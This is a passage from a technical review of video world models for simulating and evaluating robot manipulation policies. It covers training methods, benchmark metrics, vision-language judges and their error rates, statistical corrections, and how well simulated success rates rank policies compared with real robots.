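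In that small test, the models trained on 15-frame clips of a robot pushing objects and then generated 30 frames. Jeon and colleagues measured the results with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where lower is better. On the frames beyond the training length, Step Forcing scored 0.077. The other four methods were plain training on real frames, diffusion forcing, and two that train on the model's own output, and they scored between 0.106 and 0.112. Plain training was the best of these four, so neither noisy context nor self-generated context improved the score by itself.

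### Reinforcement learning on long rollouts

Bardhan and colleagues train Ctrl-World on complete self-generated histories, using reinforcement learning to compare alternative continuations. They start from one real observation and its recorded actions, and have the model generate between zero and nine clips in a row. They then freeze that history, including its errors, and generate 16 different continuations from it. They score each continuation by how closely it matches the real frames from all three cameras. The trainer rescales the scores within the group to a number r from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and updates the model using the five best and five worst continuations.

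To learn from a continuation x, the trainer adds noise to it and asks both the current model and a reference copy for the clean version. Call their answers x_new and x_ref. It combines them in two ways,

x⁺ = (1 − β)x_ref + βx_new  and  x⁻ = (1 + β)x_ref − βx_new,

and minimises

r‖x⁺ − x‖² + (1 − r)‖x⁻ − x‖²,

where β sets the strength of the effect. For a good continuation the first term dominates and pulls the current model towards x. For a bad one the second term dominates. Since x⁻ is the mirror image of x⁺ on the other side of the reference, bringing x⁻ closer to x pushes the current model away from it.

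After this training, LPIPS error on 11-second replays of recorded actions fell from 0.081 to 0.070 for the fixed cameras and from 0.310 to 0.277 for the wrist camera. The new model did better on about 98% of the test sequences, and people preferred its video in 174 of 217 comparisons. Both models still got worse as the rollouts got longer.

The benefit for policy evaluation is less certain. Across three tasks and three policies, the correlation with real results rose only from 0.796 to 0.822. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. A simpler version, in which the model was trained to reproduce the real frames from its own history, almost matched the full method. Its LPIPS was 0.119 against 0.116 for the fixed cameras, and the same for the wrist camera. Jeon and colleagues' objection may apply here too, because the highest score goes to the continuation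 most like the recording, even if the model has to move a mug into a gripper that has drifted away from it.

### WMBench

Each of these studies tests a few design choices on its own data. Ma and colleagues tried to compare many choices on one benchmark, WMBench, which contains 2,989 paired trajectories from eight tasks. About half are human-operated demonstrations, and the rest are successful and failed rollouts from several checkpoints of the GigaBrain policy. The training set has about 23 hours of video, and the test set has two hours from separate episodes.

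The study's headline figure is 324,000 simulated rollouts, but these are short generated segments, which the team sampled from the entries of more than 100 groups in a public competition. A complete trial chains together 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 trials. Three people scored each one on a four-level scale:

- 3: the trial ends as the real one did, and the video is accurate throughout.
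- 2: the ending is right, but objects deform or contacts look unrealistic.
- 1: the ending is wrong, but the video remains stable.
- 0: the ending is wrong and the video falls apart.

Ma and colleagues describe these trials as closed-loop, but several of their measures compare the generated video with the real one frame by frame or check that the arm follows the recorded path. Those results are best read as action replay.

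The team calculated how well automatic metrics tracked the human score across the competition entries:

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject Consistency | Whether objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | A vision-language model's rating of perspective, lighting and occlusion | 0.86 |
| Instruction Following | A vision-language model's rating of whether the video matches the instruction | 0.84 |
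| Semantic Alignment | Similarity between text descriptions of the real and generated videos | 0.11 |
| Interaction Quality | A vision-language model's rating of contact, force and friction | −0.11 |
| Photometric Consistency | Stability of surface textures | −0.42 |
| Background Consistency | Stability of the scene | −0.45 |

The last two metrics fail because a frozen image scores very well on them despite showing none of the actions. Interaction Quality should matter a great deal for manipulation, but current vision-language models judge physical realism poorly. The highest correlations are somewhat inflated because the human score includes a point for visual quality. As a group, the visual metrics had the highest correlation, 0.78, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that faithfulness to actions over long trials matters more than realism. Both can be true if a video that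 still looks good after 30 segments usually hasn't drifted.

Ma and colleagues compared three ways of feeding actions into the same small video model, along with a version that received no actions. For the main camera, they drew the gripper's future positions as an image, which they call a pose map. The wrist cameras move, so for those they supplied a map of the starting point and direction of each pixel's line of sight.

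| How the actions enter | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|
| No actions | 0.158 |
| Cross-attention: the frames look up the actions as they would words in a prompt | 0.162 |
| ControlNet: a side network converts the maps into extra features | 0.257 |
| Concatenation: the maps are extra channels of the noisy latent | 0.353 |

Trajectory accuracy measures how closely the arm's path in the video follows the real one. Matching actions to locations in the image evidently helps, because the network no longer has to infer where a movement in space will appear on camera. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the concatenation version has exactly the same scores as the finished small GigaWorld-1 model and may have benefited from other improvements as well. Cross-attention can also work, since RoboWorld uses it and still ranks policies much as real tests do.

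Adding memory also seemed to make a large difference. Ma and colleagues used FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is better). In the last 8 seconds of a 40-second rollout, FID was 317 without memory and 122 with it. But the gap was already wide in the first 8 seconds, at 220 without memory and 41 with it, when there was little to remember, so again something else may have differed between the models.

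The study compared six existing video models with GigaWorld-1, after further training them all on the same data. Model size did not reliably predict quality. The 22-billion-parameter LTX 2.3 averaged 0.578 across six automatic metrics, below the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 at 0.595 and the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5 at 0.612. Cosmos had already been trained on robot and driving video, which Ma and colleagues think explains its lead.

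They also recommend mixing general videos of physical events into the robot data, because this raised the average score from 0.565 to 0.614. Nearly all of the gain came from Photometric Consistency, a metric they had found misleading. On the six metrics in their final comparison, the robot data alone scores slightly higher than the mix, 0.619 to 0.612. The case for adding general video is therefore weak, at least when the test scenes closely resemble the robot data.

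The larger GigaWorld-1 model, with 5 billion parameters, averaged 0.683 on those six metrics, 14.9% higher than Wan 2.2 and 11.6% higher than Cosmos. The paper's introduction calls the 14.9% improvement a gain in "evaluator-alignment", but it is based on an average of automatic video scores, including Semantic Alignment, which barely tracked the human score. The more relevant test compared success rates on four tasks in closed loop. GigaWorld-1's rates were closer to the real robot's than those of three competition models, which often overestimated success. Ma and colleagues show this only in charts and do not give an overall error.

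### Speed and computing cost

A university laboratory can train a world model of this kind if it starts from existing components. Quevedo and colleagues trained theirs on two A100 GPUs for five days. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model in about 11 hours on eight H800s, and Bardhan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for two days on eight H200s.

Generating video takes compute every time, and the most direct way to reduce it is to use fewer denoising steps. Ma and colleagues do this by distillation, training a student model to produce in six steps what its teacher produces in many. Together with faster attention code and several GPUs working in parallel, distillation made generation up to 36 times as fast.

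In October 2026, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* offered another way to save steps. Developers normally train the autoencoder only to rebuild images, and nothing in that training makes one latent easy to predict from the last. The study adds a second objective, so that the autoencoder minimises

(1 − λ) × reconstruction error + λ × temporal error.

The temporal error is the error in predicting the next latent from the current latent and the action in one version, and in inferring the action from two successive latents in another. Predictable latents tend to lose detail, so the decoder also receives an earlier frame, from which it can copy whatever hasn't changed.

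World models trained on these latents reached the baseline's final LPIPS about eight times faster than the baseline did, although the speed-up on pixel error was less than twofold. Measured by LPIPS, they also produced better images in two denoising steps than the baseline did in ten. The study then used them to evaluate three policies on 17 tasks. With ten steps, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.62 for next-latent prediction and 0.51 for the baseline, well within the margin of error. With two steps, the baseline's correlation fell to 0.21, while next-latent prediction had 0.67. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the two-step gap is too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

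RoboWorld generates 15.3 frames per second, about the speed at which its video plays, so a simulated trial takes roughly as long as a real one. Simulation saves time and labour because many trials can run at once without anyone present. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 30-second trials across eight policies in 100 hours of H100 GPU time, including the time the policies needed to choose their actions. OpenVLA's evaluation took 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 rollouts, and at that pace 4,186 real trials would take about 167 hours of labour.

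## How a generated video is scored as success or failure

In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues use RoboTwin, a physics simulator of two-armed tasks. RoboTwin counts a cup as placed on its coaster if the cup is within 3.5 centimetres of the right spot horizontally and 1.5 centimetres vertically, and both grippers are open. A judge working from generated video doesn't have these measurements, and both its mistakes and the world model's affect the success rate.

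### People, vision-language models and value heads

Human scoring is practical on a small scale. Google DeepMind's study used it for eight policies with 80 eight-second trials each, or about 85 minutes of footage. The 4,186 half-minute trials that Jeon and colleagues generated would take 35 hours to watch once.

Most groups therefore use a vision-language model as the judge. Quevedo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no. Their released code gives the model only frames 0, 20 and 40 of a rollout. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* used the same frames but replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, uses 16 frames, and *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a world model for many kinds of robot, uses 32. Using too few frames can reduce accuracy. When Quevedo and colleagues supplied only the first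 and last frames, GPT-4o judged between 59% and 83% of simulator videos correctly, depending on the group of tasks.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. Quevedo and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore which object was which when necessary, because their video was too coarse to tell some objects apart. Putting any object in the basket could then count as a success. This favours policies that reach for the wrong object. One policy in Jeon and colleagues' study failed in this way, both on the real robot and in the generated video.

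Binary scoring can also count the world model's errors against the policy. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, the trial counts as a failure. Jeon and colleagues instead have GPT-4o score progress from 0 to 5, so the policy still gets points for what it did before the video went wrong. They instruct GPT-4o to check for physical inconsistencies only in the wrist camera's view, where most of them appear, and to assess progress only in the fixed views. Across eight policies, the rank correlation with real results was 0.970 with this rubric and 0.922 with binary scores. The difference is small, since two extra swaps between neighbouring policies in the ranking would account for it. A rubric score can help a developer choose between policies, but it doesn't show how often any of them succeeds.

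1X's world model scores its own videos. It predicts the coming frames and, from the same internal representation, a value for how well the attempt is going. In the training data, the last frame of each attempt has the value +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, and 1X discounts backwards from there to get values for the earlier frames. This removes the need for a separate scoring model, but it requires labelled attempts at the task. On a shelf task where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the model predicted the outcome correctly 63% of the time. This rose to 71% when 1X added a much larger set of data from another task. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes another world model that predicts its own reward, with an average accuracy above 80%.

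These percentages aren't comparable with those for a separate judge, because the network has to predict the result of the actions as well as recognise success. The shared representation is also a weakness, because if the network wrongly predicts that a grasp will hold, it will probably both show the object in the air and give the attempt a high value.

### Accuracy on real and simulated recordings

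A judge's sensitivity is the share of successes it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failures it labels as failures. The average of the two, balanced accuracy, is 50% for a judge that guesses or always gives the same answer. Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on recordings with known outcomes, and *OSCAR* tested GPT-5 the same way on clips from RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark that several institutions run together.

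| Judge | Recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Quevedo and colleagues) | LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (Quevedo and colleagues) | RT-1, a real robot | 81% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (*OSCAR*) | 100 real RoboArena clips | 66% | 90% |

In all three tests, the judge was stricter than the true labels. Quevedo and colleagues consider this the safer error because it avoids inflating a policy's score.

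*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 69%, down from 89% on the RT-1 recordings. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on whether two things had made contact, as with a peg that stops just short of its hole. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks. They tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, the opposite of the strictness in the table. More reasoning didn't remove this bias, but cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best available judge may now score above 77%.

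Judges trained specifically for robots have not consistently outperformed general-purpose models. Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five purpose-built detectors scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model on about 52,600 robot episodes. On new episodes from one robot model, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.993, where AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On robots and laboratories absent from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the same model without the extra training. A specialised judge therefore seems worthwhile for a team that always tests on the same robot, and of doubtful value otherwise.

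### Why generated video is harder to judge

In a real recording, objects persist. If a banana is on the table in the first frame and in the bowl in the last, the robot almost certainly put it there, so a judge can safely infer success from the ending. In a generated video, the banana might have jumped into the bowl or dissolved and reappeared there. Quevedo and colleagues show examples in which an orange disappears and a stove glows red before the gripper reaches the switch. A judge that sees only three frames of the stove video would have little chance of noticing that the robot didn't turn the stove on.

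Sometimes the correct score is unclear. If a mug in the generated video turns into a bowl on the way to the shelf, reasonable people could disagree about whether the robot put the mug away.

A judge's accuracy on real recordings may therefore not carry over to generated videos. Navasardyan and colleagues criticise WorldGym because its developers checked the judge on RT-1 recordings and then applied it to generated ones. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) gives some idea of the possible drop. Its judge, GPT-5.4, matched the simulator's verdict on 81.6% of 256 original clips, but on only 64.5% and 66.4% of the versions generated by two world models. Some of this drop must come from generated videos that ended differently from the originals, and these figures can't separate those cases from misjudgements.

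To isolate the judge's share of the error, people have to label what the generated videos show. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such labels for 468 clips. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with them 74.4% of the time and had an F1 score of 69.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are correct. The exact figures may not apply to the systems discussed here, because these generators followed text instructions rather than robot commands and most of the judges were small.

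The judges also had opposite biases. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B labeled too many clips as successes, Qwen2.5-VL labeled too many as failures, and combining the judges did not solve the problem. A made-up example shows a possible reason. Suppose a lenient judge has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, a strict judge has the reverse, and their errors are independent. Each has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. If a clip counts as a success only when both judges label it one, sensitivity is 47.5% and specificity is 97.5%. If one judge is enough, these figures are reversed. Either rule changes the mix of errors but leaves balanced accuracy at 72.5%.

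Several groups have adapted the judge's prompt to generated video. *World-Gymnast* (2026) warns the judge that the video may contain artifacts but doesn't say how to treat them. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) requires the judge to state what caused the outcome before giving a verdict. The possible causes include the robot grasping the object, the object teleporting, and the object vanishing. This is a sensible way to stop the judge from relying on the last frame.

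However, asking a judge to look for faults can lead it to report faults that aren't there. *RoboGaze* (2026) tested fault-finding judges on clips from five generators and found that standard judges correctly assessed only 17% of the fault-free clips. Adding a critic that checks each reported fault raised this to 85%.

Zhang and colleagues use a more laborious procedure that includes human review. Two models from different developers, Doubao-Seed-2-1-Pro and ChatGPT 6, labelled every video and gave the same label to 90.1% of them. An expert settled the rest. Because two models can share a bias, people also checked some of the matching labels, a sample equal to a tenth of the whole dataset, and agreed with 97% of those they checked. People therefore review only about a fifth of the videos. In the simulated tests, the simulator's rules decide the reference outcomes, but the labels for generated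 trials come from video. A cup four centimetres off target fails under RoboTwin's rules but could easily pass on video, which would make the world model seem to overestimate success more than it does.

### How judge errors distort a success rate

Let p be the true share of successes among the generated videos, and q the share that the judge calls successful. With sensitivity s and specificity c,

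q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p).

The first term counts the successes that the judge recognises, and the second counts the failures that it mistakes for successes. Take a fairly good judge with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and two policies that succeed in 30% and 60% of their trials:

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.375

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.600

The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. The weaker policy gains 7.5 points because it has more failures that the judge can mislabel as successes. The better policy's score is exactly right only because the two kinds of error cancel at a 60% success rate. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would score 82.5%.

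With this judge, the measured gap between two policies' success rates is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, here 0.75, so it takes more trials to detect. Telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes 356 trials of each with perfect scoring and about 644 with this judge.

1X claims that a world model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. If the 70% applies equally to successes and failures, the same factor is 0.4, and the 15-point difference shrinks to 6. Picking the right checkpoint 90% of the time would then take roughly 230 generated trials per checkpoint, which is feasible in simulation.

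### Correcting for the judge

If s and c are known, the equation can be turned round:

p = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

For the weaker policy this gives (0.375 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.30, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by s + c − 1. With the judge above, the margin of error grows by a third. At GPT-4o's average of 69% balanced accuracy in *FailBench*, the divisor is 0.38, which makes the margin 2.6 times as wide. Matching the original precision then takes about seven times as many trials. At 50% balanced accuracy, the divisor is zero and the correction is undefined.

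Developers also have to estimate s and c, usually from few examples. *OSCAR*'s specificity of 90% was estimated from 50 failed clips, so the true value could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. If that judge passes 30% of a policy's trials, the corrected success rate is 36% at a specificity of 90%, but 20% at 79% and 42% at 96%. The correction can also give an impossible result. With the 85% specificity assumed earlier, a policy that passes 10% of its trials gets a corrected rate of −7%, a sign that the assumed false-positive rate is too high for that policy.

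The formula also requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every policy. When they differ, even the ranking can be wrong. For example, policy A might succeed 60% of the time and fail conspicuously, by knocking things over, so that the judge catches 95% of its failures. Policy B might succeed 50% of the time and fail by narrow misses, of which the judge catches only 60%. If the judge recognizes 90% of each policy's successes, A scores 56% and B scores 65%. The contact results in *FailBench* make this a realistic worry, especially when developers compare an early checkpoint that fumbles with a later one that nearly succeeds. Developers can correct for this by having people label some generated videos from each policy and estimating the error rates separately, but this reduces the labour saved by using an automatic judge.

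Even a perfect correction recovers only the success rate inside the world model. If the video model shows a successful grasp after commands that would have missed on the real robot, the judge correctly labels the video a success, and the correction leaves that false success in the score.

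## How well the scores rank policies on real robots

A success rate from generated video includes the errors of both the world model and the judge. If those errors affect every policy about equally, the scores will still rank the policies correctly, which is enough for a developer who only has to choose between policies. Researchers check the ranking by running the same policies on a real robot and comparing the two sets of scores, usually with the Pearson correlation r, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), or both.

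### Pearson correlation and MMRV

Suppose there are n policies. Let xᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and yᵢ its predicted success rate, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all the policies. Then

r = Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The numerator is large when the policies that do better than average on the robot also do better than average in the world model. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, though not necessarily the line where predicted and real rates are equal, so a world model that halved every success rate would still have an r of 1.

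MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 system for testing real-robot policies in a physics simulator. It looks at pairs of policies. If the predicted scores put policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation vᵢⱼ is the real gap between them, |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If the order is right, the violation is zero. Each policy then counts with its worst violation:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ.

Take three policies that succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time on the real robot, and suppose a world model predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. The averages are 56.7% and 41.7%, so

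r = (0.0194 + 0.0044 + 0.0578) / √(0.1267 × 0.0717) ≈ 0.86.

The only pair in the wrong order is the top two, which are really 20 points apart. Both of them count with 0.2 and the third policy with zero:

MMRV = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13.

A developer who trusted these scores would pick the policy that succeeds 60% of the time and discard the one that succeeds 80% of the time, despite the correlation of 0.86. About 70% of the numerator of r comes from the third policy, which almost any evaluator would have placed last.

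It helps to have both r and MMRV because they can mislead in opposite ways. One very bad policy can raise r, as it does here. MMRV can never exceed the largest real gap between policies, so it is always small when the policies perform similarly. If three policies have real success rates of 60%, 62% and 65% and the world model reverses their order, MMRV is still only 0.04. When Li and colleagues compared action formats for WorldEval, their own format had an r of 0.94 but an MMRV of 0.19, so at least one pair of policies with a real gap of 19 points or more must have come out tied or in the wrong order.

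Both numbers are also unreliable when there are few policies. The usual confidence interval for r uses Fisher's transformation, z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies. For eight policies and an r of 0.9, the 95% interval for z is 1.47 ± 1.96/√5, or 0.60 to 2.35, which converts back to an interval for r of 0.53 to 0.98. With four policies and the same r, the interval runs from −0.45 to above 0.99, so the result is compatible with no correlation. Running more trials of each policy makes each point more precise but doesn't increase n. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent of each other, which is doubtful for checkpoints from a single training run.

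### The main comparisons

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the conference version of work first described in a preprint by Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025). The first preprint compared policies in a simulator, whereas the conference version compares success rates in the world model with those of real robots. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of the same name, trained on DROID, a public dataset of about 95,600 recordings of a Panda arm in 564 scenes.

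*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes small, fast models trained on recordings from a two-armed robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HF-WM, a system trained partly on videos of human hands.

| System | What was compared | Loop | Judge | Agreement with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
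| 1X World Model, 1X | Checkpoints of several policy designs on one task with the EVE robot | Unclear | The model's own value estimate | Checkpoints with clearly higher scores usually did better |
| WorldEval, Li and colleagues | 4 policies on 3 tasks with a two-armed AgileX robot, 40 rollouts per task | Probably open | Gemini 2.0 | r from 0.89 to 0.98 per task; mean MMRV 0.04 |
| WorldGym, Quevedo and colleagues | VLAs of different versions, sizes and checkpoints, starting from real photographs | Closed | A vision-language model | High correlation; order preserved |
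| Ctrl-World, Guo and colleagues | General-purpose policies on a Panda arm | Closed | People | Order preserved |
| Veo, Google DeepMind | 8 checkpoints on 5 tasks with a two-armed ALOHA 2 robot, 80 combinations of scene and instruction | Closed | People | Strong correlation; accurate order |
| Veo, altered scenes | The best of those checkpoints under four kinds of scene change | Closed | People | r 0.86; MMRV 0.06 |
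| Interactive World Simulator, Wang and colleagues | 4 kinds of policy, with intermediate checkpoints, on 4 tasks with an ALOHA robot, 20 starting scenes per task | Closed | A separate point score for each task | r from 0.85 to 0.99 per task |
| RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues | 8 RoboArena policies on a Panda arm, 4,186 generated trials | Closed | GPT-4o | r 0.989 for progress scores, 0.901 for success rates |
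| HF-WM, Tu and colleagues | 6 RoboArena policies on a Panda arm, the same 90 sessions for each | Action replay | GPT-5 | r 0.983; MMRV 0.002 |

The agreement is good throughout, but the rows report different kinds of correlation. Some are across policies on one task, some are across policies after averaging over many tasks, and one is across conditions for a single policy. The closed-loop results are the most relevant to a developer who wants to replace real trials.

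### Closed-loop results

RoboWorld has the largest closed-loop comparison in the table. Jeon and colleagues started each trial from the first camera images of a real RoboArena episode, let the policy run for 30 seconds in the world model, and compared each policy's average score with its place on the RoboArena leaderboard. The correlation was 0.989, with a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 0.998, which is narrow for eight policies.

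That figure depends on the scoring method. It uses the judge's 0-to-5 progress score, and the correlation falls to 0.901 with plain success rates. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the correlation is 0.944 for progress scores and 0.876 for success rates. When the judge could also use the wrist camera to decide whether the task had succeeded, the rank correlation dropped from 0.970 to 0.862. The headline figure comes from the best of several scoring schemes compared on the same eight policies, so it is probably slightly too high. Even the lowest figure is good evidence that the model can be used to distinguish strong policies from weak ones. The correlation also rose as the team added more trials in more scenes.

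The world model was trained on DROID, which uses the same robot and camera arrangement as RoboArena, but the RoboArena episodes come from other environments, so memorised scenes can't explain the agreement. Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to turn 175 of the starting photographs into places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft interior. After they discarded bad edits, 746 starting scenes remained, and the scores from these had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Nobody ran the policies in real versions of these places, so the result shows only that a new backdrop barely changes the model's ranking. If some policies cope worse in such places, an unchanged ranking would be wrong.

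Google DeepMind did check altered scenes on hardware. It first compared eight checkpoints of one VLA in ordinary scenes, varying the instructions by rephrasing them, misspelling words and using other languages. The world model ranked the checkpoints accurately, although the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The team then edited photographs to create out-of-distribution scenes with cloths, soft toys (small or large) and unfamiliar objects, and rebuilt these scenes as closely as possible with real props. The whole study involved more than 1,600 real trials.

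For the best checkpoint, the world model predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most, and tests on the real robot gave the same order. The correlation of 0.86 comes from only a handful of conditions and its uncertainty interval includes zero, so the agreement about which changes matter is more persuasive. Such a result can help a developer decide what training data to collect next. When five checkpoints were compared under each kind of change, the scores tracked the real results well for backgrounds and toys. Every checkpoint did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to detect.

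Wang and colleagues trained a separate world model for each task. Each model learned from about 600 recorded episodes of unscripted interaction, which one person collected in around six hours. They tested four kinds of policy (Diffusion Policy, ACT, π0 and π0.5), including intermediate checkpoints as well as finished ones. The score measured progress, such as the number of clips a rope had been threaded through or pieces swept into a tray. Its correlations with real-robot results on the four tasks were 0.85, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.99.

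These correlations are some of the most useful in the table because they were measured within single tasks on a real robot. But all 20 starting scenes for each task resembled the world model's training data, and half-trained checkpoints tend to be much worse than finished ones, which makes ranking easier. On the other hand, 20 trials give a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome. Such noise usually lowers r, so the underlying agreement may be stronger than the reported correlations. The world model's scores were slightly too high on three of the tasks, but this had little effect on the ranking.

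1X tested its model on the choices its developers actually face. In the real trials, the robot picked up objects and dropped them into a station for ten minutes at a time. A person reset the scene after three failed grasps in a row or when the robot got stuck. The company calculated a task score as

(successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts,

so a run with 40 attempts, 20 successes and 2 resets would score (20 − 6 + 12)/40 = 0.65. The operators didn't know which policy was running. 1X compared these scores with the success rates its world model predicted for checkpoints throughout training. A checkpoint with a much higher predicted rate was also likely to do better on the robot, but the margins didn't always match.

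Comparing whole training runs gave clearer results than comparing single checkpoints. The world model correctly scored policies with a larger image encoder above those with a smaller one, and policies that received the robot's joint positions above those that didn't. 1X also tested two ways of sampling actions on four policy designs. The same method had slightly higher predicted scores on all four, and the company says it generally did better on the robot too. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all four comparisons about one time in eight, so this is only moderate evidence. It does show how a developer can combine several comparisons to get a useful answer from an evaluator that is too noisy to separate two checkpoints.

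Guo and colleagues had people label trials generated by Ctrl-World, and they report that the resulting order of policies matches the real one. They stress how well the model reflects a policy's ability to follow instructions. This is probably easier to predict than success, since it depends mostly on which object the arm goes to and less on whether the grip holds. Bardhan and colleagues, who used Ctrl-World as the starting point for their reinforcement learning, later measured a correlation of 0.796 with real results across three policies and three tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model in WorldFailBench, where the reference is a simulator, and found an average correlation of only 0.17 within tasks.

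### Replay results

HF-WM has one of the highest correlations in the table, but its test was easier. For each of the 540 trials, Tu and colleagues gave the model the first image and all the actions the policy had already carried out on the real robot. The model generated the video, and GPT-5 judged whether the task had succeeded. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The only contribution to MMRV came from two policies that tied in the predictions but were one success apart on the robot. One success in 90 is a gap of 0.011, which gives an MMRV of 0.002 when averaged over six policies.

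Recorded actions contain a lot of information about how a trial went. A policy that has grasped a cup carries it to the shelf, while one that has missed may hover, go back or try again. A judge could therefore sometimes guess the outcome from the arm's movements, even if the objects looked wrong in the generated video. The result is best read as evidence about predicting the outcomes of given actions, not about closed-loop use.

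The average error of 2.4 points is surprisingly small given how often the judge was wrong in other tests. In the *OSCAR* tests on real RoboArena clips, GPT-5 recognised 66% of successes and 90% of failures. At those rates, a policy that succeeds half the time would score 38% even on perfect video. Either GPT-5 was much more accurate on these 90 sessions, or the world model generated some false successes that offset the real ones the judge missed. In the second case, the close match would be partly luck and might not hold with a different judge.

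Li and colleagues say WorldEval is meant to reproduce only the relative performance of policies. They compared Diffusion Policy, OpenVLA, DexVLA and π0, and found correlations of 0.96 for placing a cup, 0.89 for striking a block and 0.98 for handing a block between arms. Each correlation comes from just four policies, and with so few, the confidence interval for an r of 0.94 would run from −0.20 to nearly 1. The ranking was fully correct on two of the three tasks, which is more convincing because a random ordering of four policies would be right only one time in 24.

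Another result in WorldEval raises doubt about the reason for this agreement. The paper also reports FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, for each policy's videos. On the simple tasks, FID alone closely tracked the real success rates, although it doesn't measure whether the robot completed the task. Weaker policies evidently led to worse-looking video. Unfamiliar vectors from a policy network can degrade WorldEval's video, so the model could rank the policies correctly without showing how the weaker ones really fail. On the harder task of clearing a table, FID tracked the real success rates much less closely.

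In 2026, some of the WorldEval researchers introduced dWorldEval, which is built on discrete diffusion. Zhang and colleagues group dWorldEval with WorldEval, WorldGym and Ctrl-World as systems whose developers validate them by comparing success rates across policies.

### Why the reported agreement varies

When a study has only a few policies but many tasks, a single correlation calculated over every combination of policy and task can be high even if the world model can't rank the policies. In the following made-up example, the world model puts the three policies in exactly the wrong order on both tasks.

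| | Easy task, real | Easy task, predicted | Hard task, real | Hard task, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Policy B | 85% | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| Policy C | 80% | 85% | 10% | 15% |

Within each task the correlation is −1. Over all six pairs it is 0.97, because the world model correctly predicts which task is easier. Knowing which task is easier is useful, but it doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

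RoboWorld and HF-WM avoid this problem by averaging each policy's results over all its tasks before calculating r. Averaging also cancels errors that vary from task to task. Suppose one policy is really 10 points better than another on every task, and the world model's error for each policy on each task is random, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The model then ranks the two correctly 68% of the time on a single task, but 98% of the time when scores are averaged over 20 tasks. A model that reliably identifies the better policy overall therefore gives little assurance about which is better on any one task.

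The correlation depends just as much on how widely the policies' real success rates vary. If a world model's predictions have a random error of 10 points and the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across policies, r will be around 0.95. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same model will get about 0.45. Studies that compare policies of very different strength, or early checkpoints with late ones, therefore tend to report high correlations. Google DeepMind's test with unfamiliar objects had too narrow a range, because every checkpoint was close to the bottom of the scale.

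Familiarity with the scenes probably explains less of the variation than one might expect. It may well have helped Wang and colleagues, whose starting scenes all resembled the training data. But RoboWorld and HF-WM both reached correlations above 0.98 on RoboArena scenes, which neither model was built around. Both models had already been trained on recordings of the robot, a Panda arm. The results suggest that a new room matters less than a new robot or an unfamiliar object would, although no study in the table varies all three.

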